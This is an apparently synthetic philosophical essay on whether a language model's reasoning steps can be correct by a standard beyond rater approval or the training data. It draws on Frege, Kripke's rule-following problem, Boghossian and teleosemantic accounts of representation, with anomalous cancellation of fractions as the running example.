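# Whether language model reasoning can be correct by a standard beyond rater agreement or training data

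## The question and its terms

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes new text by making such predictions one after another. In recent years developers have trained many of these models to write out intermediate working before they give an answer. This working is called a chain of thought, and each unit of it is a step. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. Given an arithmetic problem, it may restate the problem, try a method, switch to another and then write a result.

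People and computer programs judge the steps in a language model's reasoning right or wrong. For example, a mathematician might strike out a line, or a program might compare the final number with an answer key. Such a verdict may be true only because competent judges agree on it, or because the step fits the text the model learned from. Or there may be a further standard, such as logic or the way the world is, by which both the judges and the text could be mistaken. Developers train models on these verdicts, so the models come to produce more of whatever is marked right.

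### Making a reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network a corpus that often runs to trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The network reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" becomes more probable. The adjustment depends only on how probable the network made the actual next token, so a sentence in the corpus counts the same whether it is true, false or a line from a novel. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow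 instructions, so developers train it further, again by imitation, on prompts paired with good responses that people have selected.

Preference tuning rewards something else. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to reproduce the rankings. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the usual formula for the reward model's error, which training pushes down on average over many pairs:

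loss = −ln σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here x is the prompt, a is the response the annotator preferred, b is the other response, r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. The language model then trains to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. The formula has no term for truth, which affects the scores to the extent that annotators prefer true responses.

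In the last stage of training, a program assigns the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics or code. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the program compares the answer with a stored one or runs tests on the code. Training then increases the probability of the responses that passed.

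Real training is less tidy than the textbook scheme. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The reasoning version then learned from about 2.25 million worked examples, with chains of thought that other models had written. Preference tuning used 200,000 prompts and no human rankings. The preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a much weaker related model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the stronger model reasons better. The final stage used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs scored the responses they could check, and a language model scored the rest. So the "human preference" in that scheme may be a guess about which of two models is better, and part of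 the "human text" may be model output.

### Cancelling the sixes

Suppose that a model has to simplify 16/64. It strikes out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath and writes 1/4. The answer is right, since 16 × 4 = 64. Doron Zeilberger tells the story of this simplification, from a probability course for engineers, in his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), which calls the cancellation "illegal". The usual name for it is anomalous cancellation, and Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, treat it as an inaccurate method that happens to reduce some fractions correctly. It works for a few others and then stops working:

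| Fraction | After striking out the shared digit | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 16/64 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 19/95 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 26/65 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 49/98 | 4/8 | 1/2 |
| 12/24 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the numerator has the digits a and b, and the denominator has the digits b and c, the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c). Striking out b leaves a/c, which equals the original fraction exactly when b(10a − c) = 9ac. For 16/64, both sides are 36. For 12/24, the left side is 12 and the right side is 36. With digits from 1 to 9, and excluding trivial cases such as 33/33, there are 720 fractions of this form, and the equation holds only for the first four in the table. Whether striking out the digit works also depends on the notation. In base nine, sixteen is written 17 and sixty-four is written 71, so striking out the sevens gives 1/1 instead of 1/4.

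Logicians call a step valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. They call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) quotes John Stuart Mill's nearly identical formula for validity from 1843: "if the premises are true, the conclusion must inevitably be so".

The equation 16/64 = 1/4 is necessarily true, so any step that concludes it meets the definition of validity, even if the premises are irrelevant. The definition becomes useful when applied to the rule behind the step. A rule is valid if no application of it leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Striking out shared digits is therefore invalid, because it also turns 12/24 into 1/4. Adding the premise "striking out a shared digit never changes the value of a fraction" would make the argument valid but still unsound, because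 that premise is false.

### Two deflationary answers

A deflationary answer to the question of correctness treats correctness as something ordinary and observable, and nothing more. There are two main deflationary answers.

On the rater view, "correct" means what suitable raters accept. Machine-learning researchers often use a similar working definition. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), for instance, counts text as truthful when it is consistent with facts on which most experts in the field agree. Using such a definition does not commit a researcher to the rater view, but Arai and Tsugawa argue for the view itself. They note that a text-only model is connected to the world only through its training text, the feedback it gets and the prompts people type, all of which people can alter at will. If people replaced every "Apples are red" in the corpus with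 "Apples are rainbow-colored", they argue, the model would probably adopt the new claim. They conclude that correspondence with the facts cannot be the standard for the model's sentences. They look instead to the practice in which people and models exchange sentences and people penalise some of those sentences, much as the philosopher Robert Brandom describes the practice of human speakers. On their account, correctness for the sentences a model ought to produce is "grounded in the preference feedback provided by humans" and in the reward model that developers build on it.

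This view is more defensible than it may sound. It does not imply that 12/24 equals 1/4 whenever a hurried annotator accepts that answer. The word "suitable" admits only judges who know the subject, have enough time and look at the whole step, and such judges reject cancelling matching digits. The view also needs no standard beyond what people can observe, and it is hard to name another standard for whether a summary is fair or a legal argument is good.

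On the distribution view, "correct" means fitting the training distribution, the statistical pattern of the text and tasks a model learned from. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution whose purpose is to approximate the distribution of texts in a language. Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of the public corpus. The model performs the same task when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" or a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring, even though a reader sees these as a fact of history, a nursery rhyme and a fact inside a novel. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*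 (2025) argues that larger models estimate likelihood better, but that this does not improve validity.

Shanahan and *Epistemological Fault Lines* both distinguish truth from likelihood. The deflationary answer goes further and holds that "correct", when applied to the model's own reasoning, can only mean fit, because fit is the only standard the model's training applied. The cancelled sixes can count as incorrect on this view too, because cancelling in mathematical writing means removing common factors, and striking out digits, where it appears, is likely to be a joke or a warning.

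Millière and Buckner warn against an argument for the distribution view that they call the redescription fallacy. The reasoning is that since pretraining minimises error in predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all a model does. This does not follow, because later training optimises for other things, and a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system computes. The distribution view is compatible with this warning, since it concerns the standard for a model's outputs and not how the model produces them. But a defender now has to count preference rankings and programmed checks as part of the "distribution", which then includes much more than text.

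### Laws of truth and laws of taking-to-be-true

The classic statement of the opposing view comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who in 1893 attacked colleagues for treating logic as a branch of psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his main charge was that they confused being true with being taken to be true. In Frege's view, psychology can find laws describing when people accept a judgement or an inference, while the laws of logic state what is true and what follows from what, regardless of who accepts it. A rule of thinking based on psychology alone can only require conformity with present habits, so it cannot be used to judge whether those habits are good. The philosopher Benno Erdmann had equated truth with general consensus. Frege replied that the laws of truth are "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation" and that truth does not depend on anyone's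 agreement.

For Frege, the laws of logic are first of all descriptive, like those of geometry or physics. They are norms for thinking only in the sense that any truth is, because people ought to accept what is true. This distinction is therefore not one between facts and norms, though it is easy to mistake for one.

When applied to language models, the contrast is an argument against both deflationary answers. Rater agreement records what the raters take to be true, and the training distribution records what many writers took to be true, together with what they made up. On Frege's view, neither can make a reasoning step correct, though either may be good evidence that it is.

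*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured this kind of gap between text and truth. It has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, against 94 per cent for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful, as we would expect if models learn the false answers from their training text. The models were GPT-3 and its contemporaries, so the scores are out of date, but they still illustrate how a model could get better at fitting its text while getting worse at telling the truth. A defender of the distribution view may reply that the benchmark only favours one part of the distribution, the reference works, over another. The defender would then need a reason for favouring that part, and the reason can't be that it is more often true, because that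 appeals to a standard beyond the distribution.

Frege's position also has weaknesses. Erdmann denied that truth is independent of agreement, and a reader who sides with him may think Frege's reply merely asserts the point in dispute. Frege also accepted that logical justification ends at the most basic laws, which have none themselves. A third difficulty is the rule-following problem, the argument that finitely many past uses of a rule fit many different rules. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that "cancel common factors" already determines what to do with the next fraction.

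### Questions that run together

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what makes a reasoning step correct, how anyone can tell that it is, and whether the correctness belongs to the model or only to the text as people read it.

An account of what makes a step correct has to give two things. The first is a correctness condition, which is what has to hold for the step to be right, whether or not anyone can tell. For the equation 16/64 = 1/4, the condition is that 16 × 4 equals 64 × 1. The second is the ground, the fact that makes this condition and no other apply to what the model wrote. The marks "16/64" might have been a date or a score, so something has to make them a fraction here and make the line a claim about the fraction's value. One candidate is the conventions of human readers. Another is the function of a state inside the model, meaning what the state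 is for, given the history of learning that kept it in place.

Multiplying out, asking a mathematician or running a program can give evidence that a step is correct. A good rater's approval may also be excellent evidence, but it doesn't make the step correct, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without being the fever. Arai and Tsugawa's argument is most open to challenge on this point. They describe the channel through which a model comes to write correct sentences, then make the further claim that correctness consists in what passes through that channel. They support this claim by arguing that, for an isolated model, there is no better candidate for what correctness consists in.

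Another question is whether the correctness belongs to the model or to the people who use its output. When a pocket calculator correctly shows 0.25, few people would credit it with getting something right as a pupil does. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, places language models in much the same position, however capable they become. On his account, people enforce correctness and answer for the consequences, and an output has whatever standing its readers give it. No test of behaviour could show otherwise, because a model lacks a place in a practice where others can challenge it and hold it to its commitments, and having such a place is not an ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that place. His position alone does not imply the rater view, because the norms could belong entirely to people and still be the norms of division, by which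 readers would be wrong about 12/24 even if they all approved the answer.

The word "correct" can also apply to a conclusion, a written step, or the process inside the model that produced them. In the running example, the conclusion is correct, the written step is wrong, and the process is unknown. The model may have struck out the sixes just as it wrote, or it may have retrieved 1/4 from memory and added working that played no part in producing the answer. Another model might write "divide top and bottom by 16", which is a correct step, but get its answer from a pattern in the digits. A written chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Valid working also does not guarantee a correct answer. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of the written working can be surprisingly uncorrelated with the correctness of the final answer, and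 that training on invalid or even nonsensical working has sometimes improved performance.

Fenoglio's account fits written steps best, because they have readers whose conventions can determine whether a step is correct. Only a few researchers read the numerical states inside a network. If a process there can be correct or incorrect, something other than readers' conventions has to make it so.

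## Whether past use or agreement can settle what is correct

Both deflationary answers explain correctness by something finite, either the text a model has learned from or the verdicts people have given. The rule-following problem is an argument that nothing of this kind can explain correctness. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised it in his *Philosophical Investigations*, and most later discussion starts from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, Kripke challenges the ordinary belief that anyone who has learned the word "plus" has grasped a general rule, which already determines the correct answer to every addition problem, however large the numbers. He asks what fact about a person makes this true.

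### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to add 68 and 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that "plus", as she has used the word until now, meant a different function called quus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gives its definition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past meaning is 5. The limit of 57 is arbitrary, since everyone has done only finitely many sums and the sceptic can always choose a number larger than any they have added. Kripke admits it is crazy to suggest that she meant quus. But if the suggestion is false, some fact must make it false, and her past use of the word can't be that fact.

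She might reply that she learned a general instruction rather than a list of sums. To add 68 and 57, she counts out a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, pushes them together and counts them all. The sceptic can then question "count" as he questioned "plus". Perhaps the word, as she learned it, meant something that gives a different result for heaps of 57 or more. If she explains "count" with another instruction, the sceptic can ask the same question about the words in that instruction.

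Her dispositions, meaning what she would say if asked, are a more promising candidate. Perhaps she means plus because she would say 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with this idea. First, some numbers are too large for anyone to add, so the sceptic can make quus differ from plus only for those numbers, where she has no dispositions. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 = 28, and if his dispositions settle what he means, he is correctly computing some function other than addition. Third, a disposition concerns what she would say, but if she means plus, she should say 125 even on a day when she is tired and would say 115.

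Kripke also considers, and rejects, the idea that someone who adds is in effect a machine whose operations embody addition. This is the candidate most like a language model, and it has the same problems. A physical adding machine can only hold numbers up to some limit, and its parts wear out. When wear changes the sums it gives, we can call the new ones wrong only if we already take it to be a machine for adding.

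Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that "the normativity of meaning" is a new name for a familiar fact, that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and to nothing else. So we must be able to read off a word's correct use from whatever gives the word its meaning. In the terms used so far, Kripke is asking for the ground of a correctness condition. Boghossian also argues that the sceptic's challenge is about whether there is a fact about what the woman meant, not whether she has enough evidence for it. The sceptic allows her perfect knowledge of her past behaviour, her mind and her body, so if she still can't point to the fact that she meant plus, there is no such fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg disagrees and defends a reading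 on which the challenge is about knowledge.

Boghossian's paper makes two further points that matter for language models. The argument doesn't assume that anyone consciously follows a rule, because following a rule in the ordinary sense already requires understanding what the rule requires. It also applies to any state that stands for something, including nonverbal states and states with no internal structure. If a pattern of activity inside a network stands for the number 16, we can ask what makes it stand for 16 and not for some quus-like alternative.

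### Fitting the training data

For a trained model, the first part of the argument becomes a short proof. Let D be a finite set of training examples and let f be a function that fits all of them. Choose an input x\* that is not in D, and any output v. Now define another function g:

g(x) = f(x) for every x other than x\*

g(x\*) = v

The functions f and g have the same error on D but can differ by any amount on the next input. The same construction works for pretraining if x\* is a passage that never occurred in the corpus. Adding x\* to the training data rules out this g, but there will be another for the next new input.

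For example, suppose someone trains a model only on 16/64 and the three other fractions for which striking out the shared digit works. Both this method and dividing out common factors fit the data. Adding 12/24 would rule out plain digit-striking, but not a method that divides out common factors for numbers of up to a thousand digits and strikes out shared digits in longer ones.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* applies Kripke's argument to models. According to the paper, the idea that meaning is use can explain why a model behaves correctly close to its training distribution, but it does not justify assuming that an expression keeps the same meaning arbitrarily far outside that distribution.

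A network's dispositions are easier to inspect than those of Kripke's woman, because anyone who has its weights can run it on 68 + 57 and see its output. But this only makes the problem of error more obvious. If the correct output is whatever the network produces, the network never makes a mistake, and there is no point in checking it.

The distribution view therefore has a problem, because its defender has to say which distribution is the standard. The corpus is finite and sets no standard for passages outside it. The model's own probabilities cover new passages, but if they were the standard, the model could never be wrong. A defender might choose what human writers would have written if they had continued. This allows the model to make mistakes, but it replaces the corpus with the writers' dispositions, including their disposition to forget to carry digits when adding. If the defender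 then counts only careful and competent continuations, they have to explain "competent" without relying on the continuations being correct.

### Agreement as a standard

On Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke accepts that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus. His "sceptical solution" replaces the question of what makes "Jones means addition by 'plus'" true with the questions of when people are entitled to say it and how saying it is useful to them. They say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for easy sums, and when his mistakes look like ordinary ones. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 does not look like an ordinary mistake. The practice is useful because it helps people decide whom to rely on, for example when they buy five apples from a grocer.

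On this account, a person considered entirely alone can't be mistaken about what "plus" requires, because without other people there is nothing to contrast with what seems right to her. This does not imply that a vote could make 68 + 57 equal 5. Kripke accepts the facts of arithmetic and questions only whether any fact about a speaker connects her word "plus" to one function rather than another.

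Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for language models that is related to this idea but bolder. It borrows Brandom's picture of conversation as scorekeeping, in which participants track what each has committed to and is entitled to claim. Because this practice is public, an individual model can be wrong by the standard of the practice, however confident its output sounds. They also extend the theory to training in which language models rate one another's outputs without human involvement.

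Those who prefer consensus to correspondence with the facts have a serious argument. Nobody can compare a sentence with the world as it is apart from all belief, because that would require stepping outside everything people believe and do. A text-only model is in a worse position still, because it has no senses. But the argument concerns how anyone could make the comparison, so it doesn't show that the sentence has no correctness condition beyond what people accept.

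### Whether everyone can be wrong

Boghossian tests the community view with an example. On a dark night, he might call a cow "horse" if it looked enough like a horse. This is a mistake, because "horse" means horse. On the community view, it is a mistake because other people wouldn't make it. But anyone with similar eyesight would make it too. The whole community is disposed to call horses "horse" and also to call some cows "horse" on dark nights. If communal dispositions settle what the word means, it means "horse or horsey-looking cow on a dark night", and calling the cow "horse" is not a mistake.

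The philosopher Crispin Wright, who proposed the community view in a 1980 book, accepted that a community has no standard to meet. His position, which he seems to have given up later, is best understood as replacing the usual idea of truth with a weaker one. Boghossian allows that the weaker idea serves some of the purposes of truth, because when people reach the same judgement independently, others usually have some reason to accept it. But he objects that it assigns the wrong meaning to almost every word.

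Raters can make systematic mistakes of the same kind. If they all look at the final answer and skim the line above it, they will all approve of the cancelled sixes. A defender of the rater view will rightly reply that these raters are unsuitable, but must then explain what makes a rater suitable. Raters with a mathematics degree and an hour for each step can still share a mistake, and defining suitable raters as those who reliably recognise correct steps makes the account circular. Boghossian's general requirement is a property that picks out the dispositions to use a word correctly without mentioning the word's meaning. Once someone has found such a property, there is no obvious reason to look for it in a community's dispositions rather than an individual's.

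People also seem to presuppose a standard of correctness when they judge each other by agreement. On Kripke's account, Smith says that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with Smith's own. But if Smith knows that he is drunk, or that age has made his arithmetic unreliable, he will not insist that Jones agree with him. He wants Jones to agree with him only when he himself adds reliably. Boghossian, who takes the point from Colin McGinn, concludes that the reference to Smith is unnecessary, and that anyone is entitled to say Jones means addition if Jones has mostly given the correct sum.

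This objection shows that people's ordinary practice relies on the idea of the sum, which Kripke never denied. It doesn't identify the fact about Smith that makes his word "sum" stand for the sum. But it does mean that agreement can't be the more basic notion in an account of how people attribute meaning.

Arai and Tsugawa's theory faces the same difficulties. Brandom himself rejected reducing norms to regularities in what people do, because this may erase the difference between what people do and what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a practice looks different from inside, where participants follow norms, than from outside, where an observer sees only dispositions. But this distinction doesn't explain what would make the participants wrong if they all approved of 12/24 = 1/4. Models that rate one another are a harder case for the theory. If two models rewarded each other for striking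 out digits, they would, on the theory's terms, be establishing that striking out digits is correct.

Their own example of the altered corpus is also a problem for the theory. They describe the switch to rainbow-colored apples as people distorting the truths of the world. But if the truth about apples were whatever the practice accepts, a thorough change to the practice would change the truth rather than distort it.

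Another problem is that annotators rank only finitely many responses, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has ranked. The proof about f and g applies here too, since many scoring functions fit the same rankings but disagree about the next response. So if human feedback is the standard, something other than the feedback has to determine what that standard requires in new cases.

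### Reliable models and deviant concepts

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, use the argument to ask whether a mathematician could ever trust a model to go on using "plus" correctly, rather than what makes a use of it correct. They assume that models will become as reliable as anyone likes, perhaps with perfect scores on every test, but argue that a model might still have picked up a deviant concept that agrees with the human one in every case so far.

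The deviation could also occur with small numbers. A model might have acquired a version of addition on which 2 + 2 = 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where 2 + 2 = 5. So checking that the model handles every symbol in a new proof correctly elsewhere would not guarantee that it handles them correctly in that proof. Tanswell and Berg don't claim that models follow rules. A random number generator might produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, which matches "add 2", although the generator was not following that rule and may print anything next. A model's outputs may likewise match addition without the model following the rule for it.

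Tanswell and Berg conclude that a model's record, however strong, gives only probabilistic grounds for belief. They compare it to the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a large number is prime with a probability as close to certainty as the user wants. Mathematicians rely on the test but don't regard a pass as a proof. In Tanswell and Berg's view, neither human checking nor translation into a formal language fully removes this limitation.

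Human mathematicians have also learned from finitely many examples, so one could object that they too might be using quus. Tanswell and Berg answer that there is specific reason to expect language models to deviate, so their argument doesn't rely on the general sceptical claim that the bare possibility of error undermines knowledge. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely extend a concept differently and are easily corrected when they do. Language models lack that shared biology and that record, and they already respond in strange and arbitrary ways.

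This reply answers the objection, but it weakens their claim that higher reliability would not help, because more evidence can change an argument that rests on specific evidence. Much of the erratic behaviour they cite comes from GPT-4 and earlier models, and they acknowledge that newer models do much better at mathematics. Half of their case for trusting people is long experience, which mathematicians can gain with models too. Models partly meet the other half, since they lack human biology but learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A strange answer is also weak evidence of a strange concept. A student who writes 2 + 2 = 5 when tired has probably slipped, and we would want to see a pattern before concluding that she means something else by "plus".

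The rule-following argument still raises a narrower but important problem. People's errors tend to take familiar forms, so a person's good record on ordinary problems is some evidence of how they will handle unusual ones. The same record is weaker evidence for a model, because we know less about which generalisations its training favours. How much weaker is an empirical question. Tests can rule out particular deviant concepts, and researchers can look inside the model for others, but we can't tell from that argument alone how likely any of them is.

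### Other replies to the sceptic

Some philosophers think that a person's dispositions can settle what is correct, even for numbers too large for her to add. Simon Blackburn compares this case to a glass on Alpha Centauri, which is fragile even though nobody will ever strike it. He holds that dispositions in general cover cases in which they cannot be displayed. In 1989 Boghossian was sympathetic to this kind of answer. He pointed out that physicists accept the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would be true if gases were ideal, and said it was up to Kripke to show that a similar idealisation of people was illegitimate. By 2015 he had changed his mind. He argued that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be the same kind of glass, but a person who could add the largest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat the chess champion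 Magnus Carlsen, but nobody concludes from this that she is able to win the title now.

The argument also applies to networks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and stores its numbers with limited precision, so beyond some length of input it has no disposition to add or to quadd. A larger network that had such a disposition would be a different network.

To account for mistakes, Jared Warren proposes that a person means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in most normal situations, where a situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who gives the sum might still mean some quus-like function and be answering incorrectly. To exclude every such function, the description of normal situations would have to mention what she means, which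 is what the proposal was supposed to explain. The proposal is also hard to apply to models, because it is unclear what a normal situation would be for one. A developer can run the same weights with different amounts of randomness and different instructions before the question, and nothing in the weights marks one setup as normal.

David Lewis argued that what a word refers to depends partly on something outside the speaker. In his view, some properties and functions are more natural than others, and where a word's use fits several candidates, it refers to the most natural one. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing for small numbers and another for large ones. Boghossian doubts that any single idea of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis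 about themselves is simplest. This second objection has less force for a network, because we don't have to suppose that a network knows directly what its states stand for.

The fractions show why a tie-breaker of this kind is hard to apply to a model. To someone who thinks in numbers, dividing out common factors is more natural than striking out digits. But a model receives strings of characters or tokens, and removing a character that occurs in both strings is a much simpler string operation than finding a common factor. So if the model ought to follow the simplest rule that fits the four lucky fractions, which rule that is depends on whether we describe the rules in terms of numbers or strings. Lewis would say that naturalness is objective and does not depend on our description. He would then need a reason to think that arithmetic is more natural than editing text for something that receives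 only text.

Machine-learning researchers have a different tie-breaker, inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Inductive bias explains why no one expects a network trained on small sums to start answering 5 when the numbers reach 57. The shared biology in Tanswell and Berg's reply may also be a form of inductive bias, since people agree about new cases partly because they are built to generalise in similar ways. But inductive bias is only a fact about what a model will do. If a network's bias leads it to learn a rule of striking out digits from the four fractions, it will get 12/24 wrong. A better-chosen bias would make its answers correct more often, but the standard for correctness has to come from somewhere else.

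Finally, primitivists deny that meaning must be explained in more basic terms. They hold that meaning plus is a state of its own kind, and that the sceptic fails to find it because he looks only among facts about behaviour, sensations and physical mechanisms. Kripke called this reply desperate and said that it left the state completely mysterious. McGinn answers that the sceptic never argued for the assumption that meaning must reduce to something else. Boghossian is sympathetic to primitivism about the contents of thoughts, but finds it implausible for the meanings of words. Even if primitivism is true, it helps little with language models. It is compatible with a mathematician meaning division by "simplify", but it provides no way to tell whether a network has a state of this kind.

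### If the sceptic is right

Even if none of these replies works, 68 + 57 is still 125 and 12/24 is still 1/2. Kripke's sceptic uses the facts of arithmetic to state his problem, so he leaves them in place. Whether one proposition follows from another is also unaffected. The sceptic denies that anything connects these facts to anyone's marks, words or thoughts. Frege's laws of truth could all hold even if nothing made a particular line of writing a claim that one of them applies to.

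So the argument can't be used to support one view of correctness for language models over the others. It applies most directly to the distribution view, which relies on a finite record of use. But the rater view also relies on a finite record, in this case of verdicts, and what raters mean by "correct" is open to the same doubt. The view that logic or the world sets the standard still needs an account of what connects a model's output to the right part of logic or the world. A critic who uses quus to show that a model's "plus" means nothing has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to a mathematician's "plus".

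It is also doubtful that anyone can hold the sceptical conclusion consistently. If all claims about meaning are false, then no sentence means anything, and a sentence that means nothing can't be false. Kripke's version avoids this problem by holding that claims about meaning don't state facts. Boghossian argues that this version fails too, because denying that a sentence states a fact requires a substantial idea of truth, and anyone who denies that there are facts about meaning has given up that idea. His argument is controversial, but if he is right, the reasoning that led to the sceptical conclusion must contain a mistake, even if nobody has agreed on what it is.

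If people do mean addition by "plus", then their language can set the standard of correctness for a step that a model writes for them to read, however that meaning is explained. The model's internal states have no such readers, but Boghossian leaves one possibility open for states of this kind. If someone could explain what it is for a mechanism to work properly, without assuming what its states mean, this might give a standard that the mechanism's actual behaviour could fail to meet.

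## Whether a model's steps can be right or wrong in their own right

Biologists can tell that a mechanism is working badly without asking what it means. A fluttering heart, for example, fails to pump blood properly, and pumping is its function because that is how earlier hearts kept animals alive. Some philosophers explain what mental states represent in a similar way. If their explanation also applies to trained networks, a state inside a model could be mistaken even if nobody ever read it. Otherwise, a model's reasoning may be correct or incorrect only because people read its text as arithmetic or English.

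### Information, use and function

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which theories of this kind have converged. A state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information, so that changing the state would change later behaviour accordingly. For example, when a model continues "The keys to the cabinet", a state that represents the subject as plural responds to "keys" and not to "cabinet", and it leads the model to write "are" instead of "is".

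Under these conditions alone, a state could never be wrong. If flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain and bees occasionally do, the state carries the information that a fly or a bee is present, which is true even when a bee triggers it. Theories that equate meaning with dispositions have the same problem with the man who always forgets to carry when he adds, because they can't count his wrong sums as mistakes.

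The usual remedy is to add that what a state represents depends on its function. The frog's state represents flies if evolution kept it because it helped frogs catch flies. When a bee sets it off, the state misrepresents the bee as a fly. In a network, training takes the place of evolution by keeping the patterns of activity that help reduce error or raise reward.

For example, suppose a state normally becomes active when two numbers share a factor greater than 1. If training kept the state because it helped the model simplify fractions, then the state is wrong when it becomes active for 12 and 25, even if the model then writes a true sentence. The state's correctness condition is that the two numbers share such a factor, and the basis for that condition is the state's history in training.

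Not everyone thinks a component's function should depend on its training history. People who study networks usually want to know how a component contributes to a task the model performs now, whatever role it had in training, and they could define its function by that contribution. But then a state's content might change when a customer found a new use for the model, and the standard of correctness would again come partly from someone else's purposes rather than from the model itself. Buckner has proposed a third option, that a state represents whatever it tends to indicate better as the system corrects its own errors. This works well for an animal that keeps learning but is harder to apply to a model whose developers freeze its weights before release.

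### From text to the world

Pretraining plausibly gives a network's states the function of tracking features of language, because tracking the subject of a sentence, for example, helps the network predict the verb. It is harder for pretraining to give states the function of tracking the world. They may well carry information about the world, since people wrote the training text in response to it, but training a network to predict the next token does not obviously select states for carrying that information.

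Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), as Millière and Buckner summarise it, argues that preference tuning can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. This training keeps states according to what they contribute to outputs that meet certain norms, including factual accuracy. Accuracy depends on the world, so the states that help produce accurate outputs can acquire this function. If this is right, a model trained only on text could represent apples and the Moon, and a camera or robot body would be neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so. Mollo and Millière also suggest, more speculatively, that pretraining alone might be enough in a tightly constrained domain such as a board game.

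Mollo and Millière take no position on whether models understand anything or have mental properties. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points this out and asks why such a connection to the world would matter without understanding. It would matter a good deal for correctness, because a frog's visual state can be wrong about a bee even though the frog has no theory of insects. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Mollo and Millière that the relevant connection is direct reference to things in the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

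This account is hard to apply to arithmetic because the number 16 doesn't cause anything. A state can respond only to numerals, so it can't carry information about the number in the way that a frog's state carries information about flies. On the other hand, arithmetic is about as constrained as a board game, and a network predicting what follows "16/64 =" in carefully written text will do better if it tracks the value of the fraction. So the case that a model has states about numbers may depend less on preference tuning than the case that it has states about apples.

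### Truth or approval

Annotators reward answers they approve of, and those answers are not always true. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers about fractions, preferring the true answer in 950 pairs and a false but more confident-sounding one in the other 50. A state in the model that tracked truth would match their preferences in 950 pairs, while one that tracked approval would match them in all 1,000. If training could find both states, it would therefore favour the one that tracked approval.

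This would bring back the rater view, at least for that state. If the state's function is to track what annotators accept, then the state is accurate when the model writes 12/24 = 1/4 for annotators who will accept the equation. The equation would be false even though nothing inside the model had gone wrong.

A defender of Mollo and Millière can reply that this confuses the reason training kept a state with the way the state helped. Evolution kept the frog's state because it helped frogs survive and breed, but it did so by tracking flies, and nobody concludes that it represents breeding. Similarly, a state in a model might have raised the reward by carrying information about shared factors. Approval would then explain why training kept the state, but the state's function would be to track those factors.

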